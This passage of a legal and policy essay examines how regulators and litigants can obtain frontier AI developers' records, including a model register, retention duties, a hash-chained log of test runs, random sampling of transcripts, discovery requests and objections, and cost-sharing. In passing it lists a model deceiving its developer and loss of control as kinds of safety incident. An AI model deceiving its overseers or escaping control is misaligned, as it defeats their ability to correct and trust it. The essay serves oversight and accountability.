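Internal models can change considerably between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, but the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose and could treat each one as minor.

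In the EU, developers that sign the code of practice, a detailed guide to complying with the AI Act, send the AI Office a full report on a model when they place it on the market. For a model they use only internally, the office mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety process. Developers that have not signed, such as Meta, may receive more requests for information. Kodama and Chen quote the Commission guidelines' explanation that the office will know less about how these companies comply.

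New York's disclosure statements, which have no equivalent in California, give the state a register of large developers but not of their models. The Act requires a statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could try to add a list of models. A developer would reply that the Act then specifies what the statement must identify and doesn't include models. The duty to file also does not apply to a model that a company trains and runs entirely outside New York.

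A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create a national register with nearly the same contents. It went to committee on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would also restrict state rules on frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those affected.

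A more useful register would list each model's codename, training compute and date of first internal use. The drafter would have to decide when a model must be registered, and Kwon and Casper compare two approaches. The law could base this on what the model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or lets it reach sensitive systems. This follows the risk more closely but depends on the company's own account. Or the law could require registration once the total computing power used to run the model passes a threshold, which is easier to verify but would include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

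Incident reports reveal a model only after something has gone wrong, and California and New York define critical safety incidents narrowly. In both states, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An incident can qualify on other grounds, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk, but the Hugging Face break-in might not have met any of them. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control.

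Employees may know that a model exists and what the company calls its records. California protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger. According to Kodama and Chen, an older law also protects any California-based employee who reports a violation of SB 53. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes that New York's Act has no whistleblower protections. Illinois's whistleblower duties take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

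The EU's AI Office runs an anonymous online channel for people who work with developers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the office can send follow-up questions without learning who the person is. The office could ask an engineer which database holds the test runs, then name that database in a formal request. Another channel takes complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model, but a model that its developer never releases has no such customers to complain about it.

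Whistleblowers are an unreliable basis for routine oversight. As Kwon and Casper note, an employee has to recognise a problem, understand why a regulator would care and risk their career. A list of models would let the regulator ask questions without waiting for an employee to come forward.

### What developers must keep

Most retention duties in these laws cover documents that a developer has published or an auditor has reviewed. In the earlier example, a developer ran a biological-weapons test nine times and published only a score of 20%. These duties would probably not protect the record of the run that scored 41%.

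| Source of the duty | What the developer must keep | For how long | Does it cover the 41% run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the current RAISE Act | Information it redacted from published documents | Five years | No, unless it redacted the run from a report |
| RAISE Act as first signed, since replaced | Details and results of tests used in its safety assessments | While the model is deployed, plus five years | Perhaps |
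| EU code of practice, on serious incidents | Incident documentation | At least five years | Only if the run led to an incident |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill, for the largest developers | Outside assessors' reports and supporting materials | At least five years | Only if the run was part of that material |

New York came closest to a real logging duty. The earlier text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required developers to record tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure. But it covered only tests "used in any assessment", and a developer could have claimed it never used the 41% run in one. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but it has no such duty.

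The FRONTIER Act's duty to keep supporting materials would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Other large developers would have to keep their yearly audit reports and anything they redacted from published documents, but not the files supporting the audits. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time.

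Developers have ordinary reasons to discard records, such as replacing an internal version, updating the software that grades answers or shutting down old models to free up chips. Saving storage space is another reason to discard checkpoints, but not logs. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so 500 checkpoints fill a petabyte. A log of 40,000 test runs at 5 kilobytes each takes up only 200 megabytes.

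Lawmakers could therefore require developers to keep every log entry and transcript for years but only some checkpoints. The obvious ones to keep are those that produced a published score or crossed a danger threshold in the company's own policy. Without the checkpoint that scored 41%, an examiner could regrade the old transcripts to check for a scoring bug but could not rerun the test. Each stored checkpoint could also be stolen, which is a good reason to keep few of them and to store the copies offline.

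These duties have to apply before any dispute begins, because a preservation order, like the one a court imposed on OpenAI in the newspapers' copyright litigation, can save only records that still exist when the court issues it.

### A minimum log of test runs

Kwon and Casper suggest that developers could keep auditable records of changes to a system, tests of its capabilities and incidents. They do not specify what each entry should contain. For test runs, the following would be enough to make a precise request possible:

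| Entry | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| Run number, which the software assigns when the run starts | Whether any runs are missing |
| Date, and the team responsible | Who saw the result before the company approved a release |
| Exact model version, and whether safeguards were on | Whether the company tested the model it released |
| Version of the test, and the tasks included | Whether two scores are comparable |
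| Prompts, tools, attempts per task and computing budget | How hard the testers tried to draw out the ability |
| Score, or the reason the run stopped | Whether the company abandoned runs that were going badly |
| Location and digital fingerprint of the transcripts | Whether the transcripts are the originals |
| Reports and memos that used the result | Which results nobody reported |

The digital fingerprint is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing the file changes the code. If each log entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, deleting or altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. The developer could still rebuild the whole chain, so every week it should send the latest hash, which reveals nothing about the tests, to the regulator or another outsider.

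Protecting the entries in a log does not show that every run was logged. The testing software should therefore create the entries automatically, which also spares researchers paperwork that might discourage them from testing. The definition of a run also matters, because if the law exempts runs of fewer than ten tasks as debugging, a developer could split a large test into batches of nine. The exemption should apply only if nobody combines the scores.

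A log also can't record tests that nobody ran, and Gluck notes that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any particular test.

### An index, a sample and the rest

A requester can then ask for records in stages. It first asks for an index, which is the log without the transcripts, then draws a random sample of runs from it and reads their full records. It asks for the remaining records only if the sample gives it a reason to. Because each stage supplies the reasons for the next, the requester can justify asking for transcripts without guessing what they contain.

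Suppose the index lists 40,000 runs of dangerous-capability tests over a year, and the requester samples 300. Reviewers look for undisclosed failures, meaning runs in which the model did something dangerous that neither the index nor any report mentions. They find none. If *r* is the share of undisclosed failures among all the runs, the chance of such a clean sample is about

(1 − *r*)^300.

When *r* is 1%, this comes to 4.9%. A clean sample would be unlikely if the rate were 1% or higher, so the requester can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the rate after a clean sample of *n* runs is roughly 3/*n*.

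One per cent of 40,000 is still 400 runs, and a small number of failures could easily escape the sample:

| Undisclosed failures among the 40,000 runs | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 400 | 95% |

Sampling can therefore detect a habit of concealment but will usually miss a single hidden run, so the requester should also use the index to choose the most important runs and read all of them. In the biological-weapons example, the index would show nine runs although the developer had published only one score, and the requester would ask for all nine transcripts.

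The 1% limit holds only if the requester draws the sample, because a developer that picked the 300 runs itself could avoid every failure. The developer should deliver the index before it knows which runs the requester will choose, and then have only a few days to produce the transcripts. The requester can compare the transcripts' hashes with those in the log to detect any later changes.

The index must also be complete. If the developer left out 2,000 runs and all of them were failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.7%, despite the clean sample. The requester can test for omissions using records the developer keeps for other purposes. For example, the software that assigns jobs to chips normally records when each job ran. The requester could draw a random sample of testing jobs from those records and check that each one appears in the index.

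Reviewers can make mistakes as well. If they recognise only half of the failures they read, the upper limit doubles to about 2%.

The requester should state in the request what would trigger full production. Three undisclosed failures in the sample would suggest about 400 in total, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 80 to 1,200. That would justify asking for every run by the teams involved, and perhaps for all 40,000. A single failure might be a grader's mistake, so a second sample from the same test would be a fairer next step. Missing transcripts should count as failures unless the developer can explain the loss, because otherwise the developer would benefit from losing the worst ones.

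If a person needs two hours to review each run, the sample takes 600 hours and a full review takes 80,000, or about 40 years of one person's work. AI models can now screen transcripts much faster, which weakens the argument that full production is too much to read. Handing over 40,000 transcripts would still risk leaks, and some of the transcripts may contain dangerous instructions. The requester would also need people to check a random sample of the AI's decisions to estimate how many failures it had missed.

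### Wording the request

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a discovery request to describe each item or category "with reasonable particularity". A US agency's demand must not be too indefinite, and an Article 91 request must specify the information required. A requester who doesn't know a file's name can meet these standards by describing what the file records.

This request is badly drafted:

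> Produce all documents and communications concerning the safety testing of your AI models, including all evaluation data.

The request has no dates and covers every email that mentions a test, so the developer can reasonably object to the cost. It is also easy to evade. The developer might take "your AI models" to mean only released models, class the 41% run as research instead of safety testing, and hand over the test questions as "evaluation data". Workday's reply that its product was "an algorithm, not a model" shows what can happen when a request depends on a label.

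California's Attorney General could send this instead:

> 1. We are investigating whether the dangerous-capability results you published in 2026, including the 20% score on your biological-weapons test, misled readers about catastrophic risk, contrary to SB 53.
> 2. "Model" means any version of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, including checkpoints and unreleased versions. "Run" means any attempt to score a model on a dangerous ability, whether or not it finished and whatever you call it.
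> 3. Within 21 days, send a database export listing every run in 2026, with its number, date, model version, safeguards, settings, score or reason for stopping, and any report that used the result.
> 4. Name the systems you searched and any others that may hold such records. If you have no records of a certain kind, say so and describe how you looked.
> 5. Keep the transcripts and grading records of every listed run until we release you in writing. Keep every checkpoint that scored 30% or more on the biological-weapons test.
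> 6. We will choose 300 runs at random from your list. Within five working days of our choice, send the full records of those runs and of every run of the biological-weapons test.
> 7. If the sample contains an undisclosed failure or a run with missing records, we may ask for the records of further runs of the same test or by the same team.

The stated purpose covers all the dangerous-capability results the company published, because a purpose limited to the 20% score would not justify an index of every other test. The fourth item would have helped in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs' lawyers learned of two unsearched catalogues only by following a link. In the MiDAS litigation, Michigan's unemployment agency proposed printing records screen by screen and scanning the pages. Asking for a database export prevents a proposal like that.

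A developer without a run log would have to compile the list in the third item. In US discovery, a request for documents generally covers only existing documents. A litigant should therefore also ask for the information in an interrogatory, a written question that the other side must answer under oath.

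## Objecting to a request: what the developer must show

A developer can object even to a clear request. In federal discovery, Rule 34 requires the developer to state its grounds "with specificity" and to say whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. Without that second statement, the requester can't tell whether the objection has kept any records from it.

The developer generally has to prove the facts behind its own objection, because it knows its systems, secrets and users. For some objections, the requester must then show why it needs the records anyway. In the earlier example, a requester asked for a list of biological-weapons test runs and a sample of 300 transcripts. The developer could object badly or well:

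| Objection | Bare assertion | Objection that others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Undue cost | "The request is unduly burdensome." | The engineer who runs the database swears that the export would take 60 hours, and bases the figure on a trial export. |
| Users' privacy | "We must protect our users." | Fourteen transcripts reuse real customers' chats, and removing the names would not disguise two of them. |
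| Trade secrets | "The log is proprietary." | The prompts column would show a rival how the company draws out hidden abilities. The other columns would not. |
| Security | "Disclosure would endanger the public." | Two tasks produced working laboratory steps. The company has masked those lines and marked each place. |
| Legal privilege | "Counsel directed the testing." | The company is withholding a memo of March 3 from a named engineer to a named lawyer, asking for legal advice on the release. |

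### Undue cost

Rule 26(b)(2)(B) covers electronic data that are hard to retrieve, such as data on old backup tapes. A party does not have to search such a source if it identifies the source to the other side. If the requester goes to court, the party holding the data must show that they are not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost. The requester can still get the data by showing good cause, and the court may set conditions, such as making the requester pay part of the cost.

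The committee that drafted the rule in 2006 listed considerations for good cause, including how specific the request is, whether an easier source has the same information, and whether records that probably once existed are no longer available from easier sources. The committee also expected that a requester might first need to test the claim of inaccessibility by sampling the data or questioning someone who knows the systems. Without such a test, the requester would have to rebut a cost estimate using facts that only the other side has.

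A run log in a working database is accessible in this sense, however long it is. A developer that objects to the cost of exporting it must instead argue that the request is disproportionate.

A developer can object to the volume of data more convincingly when most of the data have little to do with the claim. Cen and colleagues report that the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* excluded the raw dataset from discovery because it was "massive compared to the datasets actually used". That limit suits a question about what a model was trained on, but it works much less well for a question about what the company copied, since a company can download a whole pirated library and train on part of it. A requester who wants to know about copying should say so, and can ask for a list of the raw data's sources, which is short even when the data are enormous.

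*New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI* shows how a developer's objection that a search is too much work can shift that work onto the requester. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI's lawyers said the company had no efficient tools for searching its training data and that a search would take either side a very long time. OpenAI instead supplied two virtual machines on which the newspapers' experts could search for their articles. The experts had to work in a single secure room in San Francisco. The publishers, who later filed a joint motion as News Plaintiffs (2026), say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and that OpenAI refused to install some of their software.

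In November 2024, after more than 150 hours of work, the newspapers lost their programs and search results on one of the machines. The newspapers said OpenAI's engineers had erased the files. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says instead that the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine's setup, which wiped a temporary drive they were wrongly using for storage. It adds that they only needed to run the searches again. The training data survived on either account, but the arrangement left the newspapers, who knew the data less well than OpenAI did, with the labour and much of the risk of error.

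The newspapers then served requests for admission that OpenAI counted at nearly 500 million. OpenAI said the newspapers should negotiate before asking a court to compel answers. It had a point, because no team of lawyers could answer that many requests. But if software can answer them all with the same search, their number is a poor measure of the work. If each took a hundredth of a second, 100 machines would finish in about 14 hours. A developer that objects to the volume of requests should estimate the machine time as well as the lawyers' time.

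The eventual compromise gave each side the work it could do easily. The newspapers supply their web addresses and six-word sequences from their articles, and OpenAI searches its training data for matches. Cen and colleagues warn that these searches can miss paraphrases, very short excerpts, and copies on other websites without the original address. The newspapers negotiated for another three months to settle which searches OpenAI would run.

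### Users' privacy

Users' conversations have no general privilege in US discovery, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for one. A developer that wants to withhold them must show good cause under Rule 26(c), which lets a court limit discovery to protect people from harms such as embarrassment or oppression. The developer should explain whose privacy is at risk, what the records would reveal, and why removing names or restricting access would not be enough. The requester can respond by accepting a smaller sample, the removal of names, or restricted access.

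In January 2025, the newspapers asked the court to make OpenAI keep ChatGPT's output logs. OpenAI replied that it had no technology for saving only the conversations that referred to their content. On May 13, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this included chats its users had chosen to delete, and says it has since restored users' control over those chats. Its objection about technology had made the privacy problem worse, because if a company can't separate the relevant conversations, a court that wants to save them has to save everyone else's too.

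The parties then argued about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. According to OpenAI, the newspapers first demanded 1.4 billion. They later sought a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI proposed 20 million. Judging either sample size requires an estimate of how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. If it does so once in a million conversations, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 20 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 44%. A sample of 120 million would narrow that to about 18%. Whether the extra precision justifies handing over 100 million more private conversations depends on what the plaintiffs have to prove.

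The newspapers accepted a sample of 20 million chat logs as a first step, but OpenAI then declined to produce the whole sample. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. This would have exposed far fewer users, but it would also have let OpenAI choose the evidence, and the newspapers could not have checked what its search had missed.

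Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample. She reasoned that conversations without any newspaper content could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting use of the material. OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that disclosure on this scale could not be proportional. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, noting that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

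OpenAI had already delivered the sample in December, with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang said this came to over a thousand per log and called the result unusable. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the end of fact discovery. A developer whose privacy objection has failed can therefore still withhold material by redacting it, so a requester should ask for the redaction rules and a small trial batch before the developer processes millions of records.

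A recent ruling in another case shows how a privacy claim can fail for lack of detail. Victims of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing OpenAI, which had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police. OpenAI asked the court to seal the account's full history, a request covering more than 4,000 pages, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not met its burden. She called its reference to British Columbia's privacy law vague and noted that the province opposed sealing the records.

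The Tumbler Ridge dispute was about what the public may see, so OpenAI had to give more compelling reasons than it would need for a protective order in discovery. But even in discovery, a developer that cites other people's interests should expect a judge to ask whether those people share its concern.

### Checking a cost claim

The News Plaintiffs now say that OpenAI's cost objections were false from the start. In May 2025, an OpenAI engineer swore that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of output logs for specific content and would have to build one. In July 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court for sanctions. They allege that the same engineer's testimony in April 2026 revealed existing search tools and a set of 78 million conversations from which OpenAI had already removed identifying details. They say OpenAI had assembled the set by June 2023, before any of them sued.

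OpenAI disputes this, and had argued earlier that the internal project behind these tools, called Giraffe, addressed a different question from the plaintiffs'. In its response, OpenAI accuses the newspapers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Much of the engineer's testimony is redacted in the public version of the motion, so outsiders can't tell how closely the tools matched the request. But the court has already found that the engineer came to his first deposition badly prepared and that his lawyers' objections impeded the questioning.

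In March 2026, Wang deferred an earlier request for sanctions and ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. By early December, no ruling on the July motion had been reported. Stein must also decide whether training on the articles was fair use, and had not done so by November 2, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

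Even if the engineer's statements were accurate, they show how a cost estimate can mislead. A developer can truthfully say "We have no tool that does this" about the exact search requested without mentioning a tool that does most of it. A requester should therefore ask whether anyone at the company has searched these records before, for any purpose, and how.

Elapsed time can also overstate the burden on staff. In August 2025, the engineer estimated that removing identifying details from 20 million logs would take three to four weeks, with one person spending a fifth of their time on it. That is less than one week of labour, plus the cost of computing. An estimate should therefore list staff hours, computing and waiting time separately.

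### Trade secrets

US law has no absolute privilege for trade secrets, as the Supreme Court noted in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979). Rule 26(c) lets a court forbid disclosure of commercial secrets or allow it only in a specified way. Courts generally ask the holder to prove that the information is secret and that disclosing it could do harm. The requester must then show that the information is relevant and necessary to the case. If both succeed, the judge weighs the need against the harm.

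A developer can prove secrecy by showing who inside the company may see the record and how it has kept everyone else out. To prove harm, it has to explain what a recipient could do with the information. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1986), a tobacco case, a federal appeals court held that broad allegations of harm without specific examples or reasoning are not enough. Meta's statement that it withheld Llama 2's data mixture "for competitive reasons" would need much more support, especially now that newer models have overtaken Llama 2.

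A court can order a company to disclose even a very valuable secret if the requester's need is strong enough. In 1985, a federal court in Delaware ordered Coca-Cola to disclose its formula to lawyers and experts for a group of bottlers. The bottlers claimed that their contracts entitled them to diet Coke syrup on the same terms as ordinary Coke, and the court concluded that they could not fairly compare the two products without the recipes. A requester who wants a data mixture should make the same kind of argument by naming the fact in dispute and explaining why the company's summary can't settle it.

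Harm also depends on who receives the secret. A newspaper can't do much with a training recipe, but its technical expert might later work for a rival developer. The court can restrict which experts see the record and what work they may take afterwards. A developer that still objects has to show why those restrictions would not prevent the harm.

### Security

A developer that objects on security grounds also has to rely on Rule 26(c), because discovery law has no special rule for dangerous technology. For model weights, the developer can easily prove that theft could cause harm, but it is harder to show that the proposed access would make theft more likely. If 200 employees can already load the weights on the company's servers, letting two supervised experts work on the same servers adds little risk, while sending a copy to a law firm would add a great deal.

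If the developer objects that a request would expose the model's weights, the requester's best answer is often that it doesn't need them. A list of test runs and the transcripts of those runs don't contain weights. The developer may still have a good objection to disclosing the parts of the transcripts that contain instructions for making a weapon.

In the Tumbler Ridge ruling, Corley refused to seal the chat logs as a whole but allowed narrow redactions of material such as tactical advice and guidance on making explosives and other weapons. A developer could handle such material the same way, masking the dangerous lines of a transcript and leaving the date, settings, score and grader's comments visible. Someone with suitable clearance could then compare a random sample of masked transcripts with the originals to check that the developer had hidden only dangerous lines.

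This objection can also reveal something about the model. If a developer published a reassuring score of 20% but says its transcripts contain working instructions for a pathogen, the requester will want to know whether the model wrote those instructions or they came from the answer key that graders use. The developer should specify the source, because instructions in the answer key are not evidence that the model is dangerous.

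### Legal privilege

The attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A requester can overcome this second protection for factual material by showing a substantial need and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere, but need does not overcome the attorney–client privilege.

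Under Rule 26(b)(5)(A), a party that withholds a document as privileged must say so and describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim, without revealing the privileged content. Lawyers usually do this in a privilege log, which lists each document's date, author, recipients, general subject and the protection claimed. An entry such as "Legal review of safety matters" gives too little detail. The requester can challenge an entry that names no lawyer or shows that the document was circulated widely for business purposes.

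Privilege covers communications, but the facts in them remain open to discovery. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected employees' answers to a company lawyer's questions about suspected bribes, and said the government could still question the same employees. An engineer's email asking a lawyer what to do about the 41% score may be privileged, but the score and the log entry that the testing software created are not.

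A developer might try to protect the test itself from disclosure by having lawyers commission it. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, its outside lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and the bank withheld the report as work product. A federal court in Virginia ordered disclosure in 2020. Mandiant already worked for the bank under an earlier contract, and the court was not convinced that the report would have been much different without the prospect of lawsuits. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators.

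By the same reasoning, a dangerous-capability test that the company's own safety policy requires before every release would rarely count as work product, because the company would have run it anyway. A special test that lawyers order after an incident to prepare a defence is more likely to qualify, so a careful company would keep routine tests separate from those ordered by lawyers.

In the copyright litigation, book authors suing OpenAI wanted to know why it had deleted two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, in 2022. OpenAI gave "non-use" as a reason, then claimed that all its reasons were privileged. In November 2025, Wang held that OpenAI had waived the privilege, partly because it had put its good faith at issue by denying wilful infringement, as Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic* explains. She ordered OpenAI to produce the communications and let its in-house lawyers be questioned.

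Judge Stein set aside the magistrate judge's ruling on OpenAI's attorney-client privilege in February 2026. OpenAI's choice of defence mattered, according to *Judge Stein reverses magistrate judge's ruling on OpenAI's attorney client privilege* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World that quotes the opinion. The company had told the court it would not argue that it acted in good faith, so it was not using privileged advice to support its case while hiding that advice from its opponents.

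The good-faith exception in California's SB 53 would make it harder for a developer accused of misleading the public to keep its legal advice secret. A developer that relies on the exception may have to disclose the advice it received about the disputed statement, or give up part of its defence to keep that advice secret.

Employees can also create unprotected records by asking an AI model for legal advice. In a February 2026 case, a defendant had used Claude to analyse his legal position and then given the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied, partly because Claude is not an attorney, according to Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026). Developer staff who ask a model whether a bad test result creates legal risk could face the same problem, though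 a court might treat them differently if a lawyer had told them to ask.

### A privilege for candid self-evaluation

Companies have long argued that they will stop examining themselves honestly if opponents can read the results. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal trial court in Washington, D.C. accepted a version of this argument and protected the minutes of meetings where hospital staff had reviewed a patient's death. Some other trial courts followed, but appellate courts have mostly rejected the argument.

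In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman sought the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to protect routine safety reviews carried out before an accident from disclosure. It doubted that disclosure would end such reviews, because companies have other strong reasons to hold them, such as avoiding injuries and lawsuits. The Supreme Court had already rejected a privilege for universities' confidential tenure reviews in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), partly because Congress had not created one.

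Developers also have other reasons to test their models, including their published safety policies and the risk of releasing something harmful. But the reasoning in *Dowling* is a prediction about behaviour, and the lawyers' advice in the Idaho Medicaid case suggests that it may not hold for optional tests.

The self-evaluation privilege is even weaker against regulators. In *FTC v. TRW* (1980), a credit-reporting company tried to withhold a study of its own system. The D.C. Circuit observed that courts had consistently refused to apply the privilege when a government agency wanted the documents.

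Congress can create a narrow privilege where it thinks candour needs protection. Since 1996, lenders that voluntarily test themselves for discrimination have been able to withhold the results from regulators and loan applicants if they take appropriate corrective action. The rules still let others learn whether the lender ran a test, when, and by what method.

A similar law for AI would let a regulator find out that the developer had run its biological-weapons test nine times, but it could hide the 41% score, the fact that matters most for public safety. Letting the regulator see the score while limiting penalties for developers that report honestly and promptly would protect candid testing with less risk to public safety.

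### When the requester is a regulator

As in these lawsuits, a developer that objects to the cost of a regulator's request should provide a sworn estimate and disclose its earlier searches, and it should redact line by line. A US agency also has to respect attorney–client privilege, and the FTC's rules require a company to log the documents it withholds. But the two-step test in Rule 26(b)(2)(B) governs lawsuits, and a company resisting an agency's subpoena usually has to meet the harder standard from *FTC v. Texaco* by showing that compliance would seriously disrupt its business.

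Trade secrecy is a much weaker objection to a regulator, because an agency doesn't compete with the developer and the law punishes officials who leak. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority. California makes it a misdemeanour for officials to divulge private business information from subpoenaed records, with exceptions for uses such as court testimony. A developer would have to explain why these penalties don't adequately protect the particular record.

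A legal duty of confidentiality does not stop hackers, so the security objection remains largely valid. A regulator that wants weights or dangerous transcripts should be ready to show its own systems are secure or to examine the material at the company. Confidentiality can also end if the regulator sues, because its evidence may enter the public court record. OpenAI would then face the kind of sealing dispute it lost in the Tumbler Ridge case.

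Privacy objections also change when the request comes from a regulator. A regulator checking safety tests seldom needs users' conversations, and should leave them out of its request where it can. A regulator that does need them may also be responsible for protecting those users. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and that OpenAI has asked a court to review the order.

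Developers should be most careful about privilege when they deal with more than one regulator. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that communications with a company's in-house lawyers are not privileged in the European Commission's competition investigations. The Court would probably take the same view of requests under the AI Act, so a developer might have to give the Commission an in-house lawyer's memo that it could withhold from the FTC.

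Most US appeals courts also hold that a company loses privilege against private plaintiffs if it voluntarily gives a privileged document to an agency. This gives a developer a legitimate reason to refuse a regulator it would otherwise help. Congress solved this problem for banks by letting them keep their privilege when they share documents with their supervisors, and a law on access to AI developers' records could copy that rule.

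## Ruling on a contested request

If a developer stands by its objection, someone has to decide whether the records are worth the cost and risk of producing them. US courts faced this problem with old emails long before it arose with AI, and they still use a method from one employment case.

### Sampling and sharing the cost

Laura Zubulake, who sold Asian shares for the bank UBS, sued it for sex discrimination and for dismissing her after she complained. She asked UBS for every email about her. UBS produced about 100 pages of emails and said that was all of them, but Zubulake herself had kept about 450 pages. Many of the missing emails were probably on 94 backup tapes, which UBS said would cost about $175,000 to restore, not counting the cost of having lawyers read the emails.

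The trial judge, Scheindlin (2003), in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, separated the data UBS could readily search from the data it could not. UBS had to search its active servers and its optical disks at its own expense. Only for the tapes would she consider making Zubulake pay, and she listed seven factors for that decision, roughly from most to least important:

1. how closely the request targets relevant information;
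2. whether the information is available elsewhere;
3. the cost of production compared with the amount in dispute;
4. the cost compared with each side's resources;
5. each side's ability and incentive to control the cost;
6. the importance of the issues in the lawsuit;
7. how much each side would gain from the information.

Courts had been using a similar list of eight factors, and in every reported case they had made the requester pay. Scheindlin thought they were assuming too much about what a search would find. One judge had held it against the requesters that they could not show the emails would be a "gold mine", but requesters can rarely show that before seeing the emails. Scheindlin avoided this problem by ordering a sample. Zubulake chose five tapes, and UBS had to restore them at its own expense and report under oath what it found and spent.

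The five tapes held 6,203 different emails, and UBS handed over about 600 of them. In one, Zubulake's supervisor told a colleague how to word a complaint about her, although he had testified that he had not solicited the complaint. He had apparently deleted the email, so it survived only on tape. But none of the 68 emails that Zubulake considered most important showed that he disliked her because she was a woman.

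The sample therefore showed that the tapes were useful, but not that they were indispensable. In July 2003, Scheindlin held that UBS had to prove that Zubulake should share the cost, and this burden tipped the close question of the tapes' usefulness slightly in Zubulake's favour. After weighing all seven factors, she charged Zubulake 25% of the estimated $165,955 for restoring and searching the other 72 tapes. UBS had to pay the rest, plus an estimated $107,695 for its own lawyers and paralegals to review the results. Only UBS could control the cost of review, and it had chosen a lawyer who charged $410 an hour. Zubulake's share came to about 15% of the combined cost. Scheindlin acknowledged that she set the exact split by judgment and fairness rather than calculating it from the factors.

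By the same reasoning, a frontier developer should pay to export its own run log. An archived checkpoint is more like a backup tape if engineers must load it onto chips before anyone can test it, and a litigant who requests it might fairly pay part of the cost. According to Esposito and Mueller, two New York litigators, the later federal rules on hard-to-retrieve data often spare companies from producing backup tapes at all.

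These rules could reward a company for storing awkward records where they are hard to reach. But Scheindlin noted that a company can't ask the requester to pay for retrieving records that a regulation requires it to keep accessible, as US securities rules do for brokers' messages. A law requiring developers to keep test logs could also require them to keep the logs accessible. Regulators don't normally pay for the records they demand, so for them the more useful parts of *Zubulake* are the sample and the sworn report of its cost.

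### A test for AI disputes

The *Zubulake* factors mostly concern money, but a developer that withholds test transcripts is often more worried about leaks. Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test that accounts for both. They wrote it for judges in lawsuits, mainly for pretrial disputes.

The judge first compares the two sides' access to each of the seven things that developers tend to have and requesters lack. The request fails if the requester could already prove its claim without more access, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has.

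The judge then compares the request with a baseline, which is the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the cause of action, meaning the facts that the law requires for that kind of claim. The request passes if

requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk.

Cen and colleagues define the benefit as what the requester would have to spend to get equivalent access on its own, and the risk as the developer's potential loss, adjusted for its likelihood.

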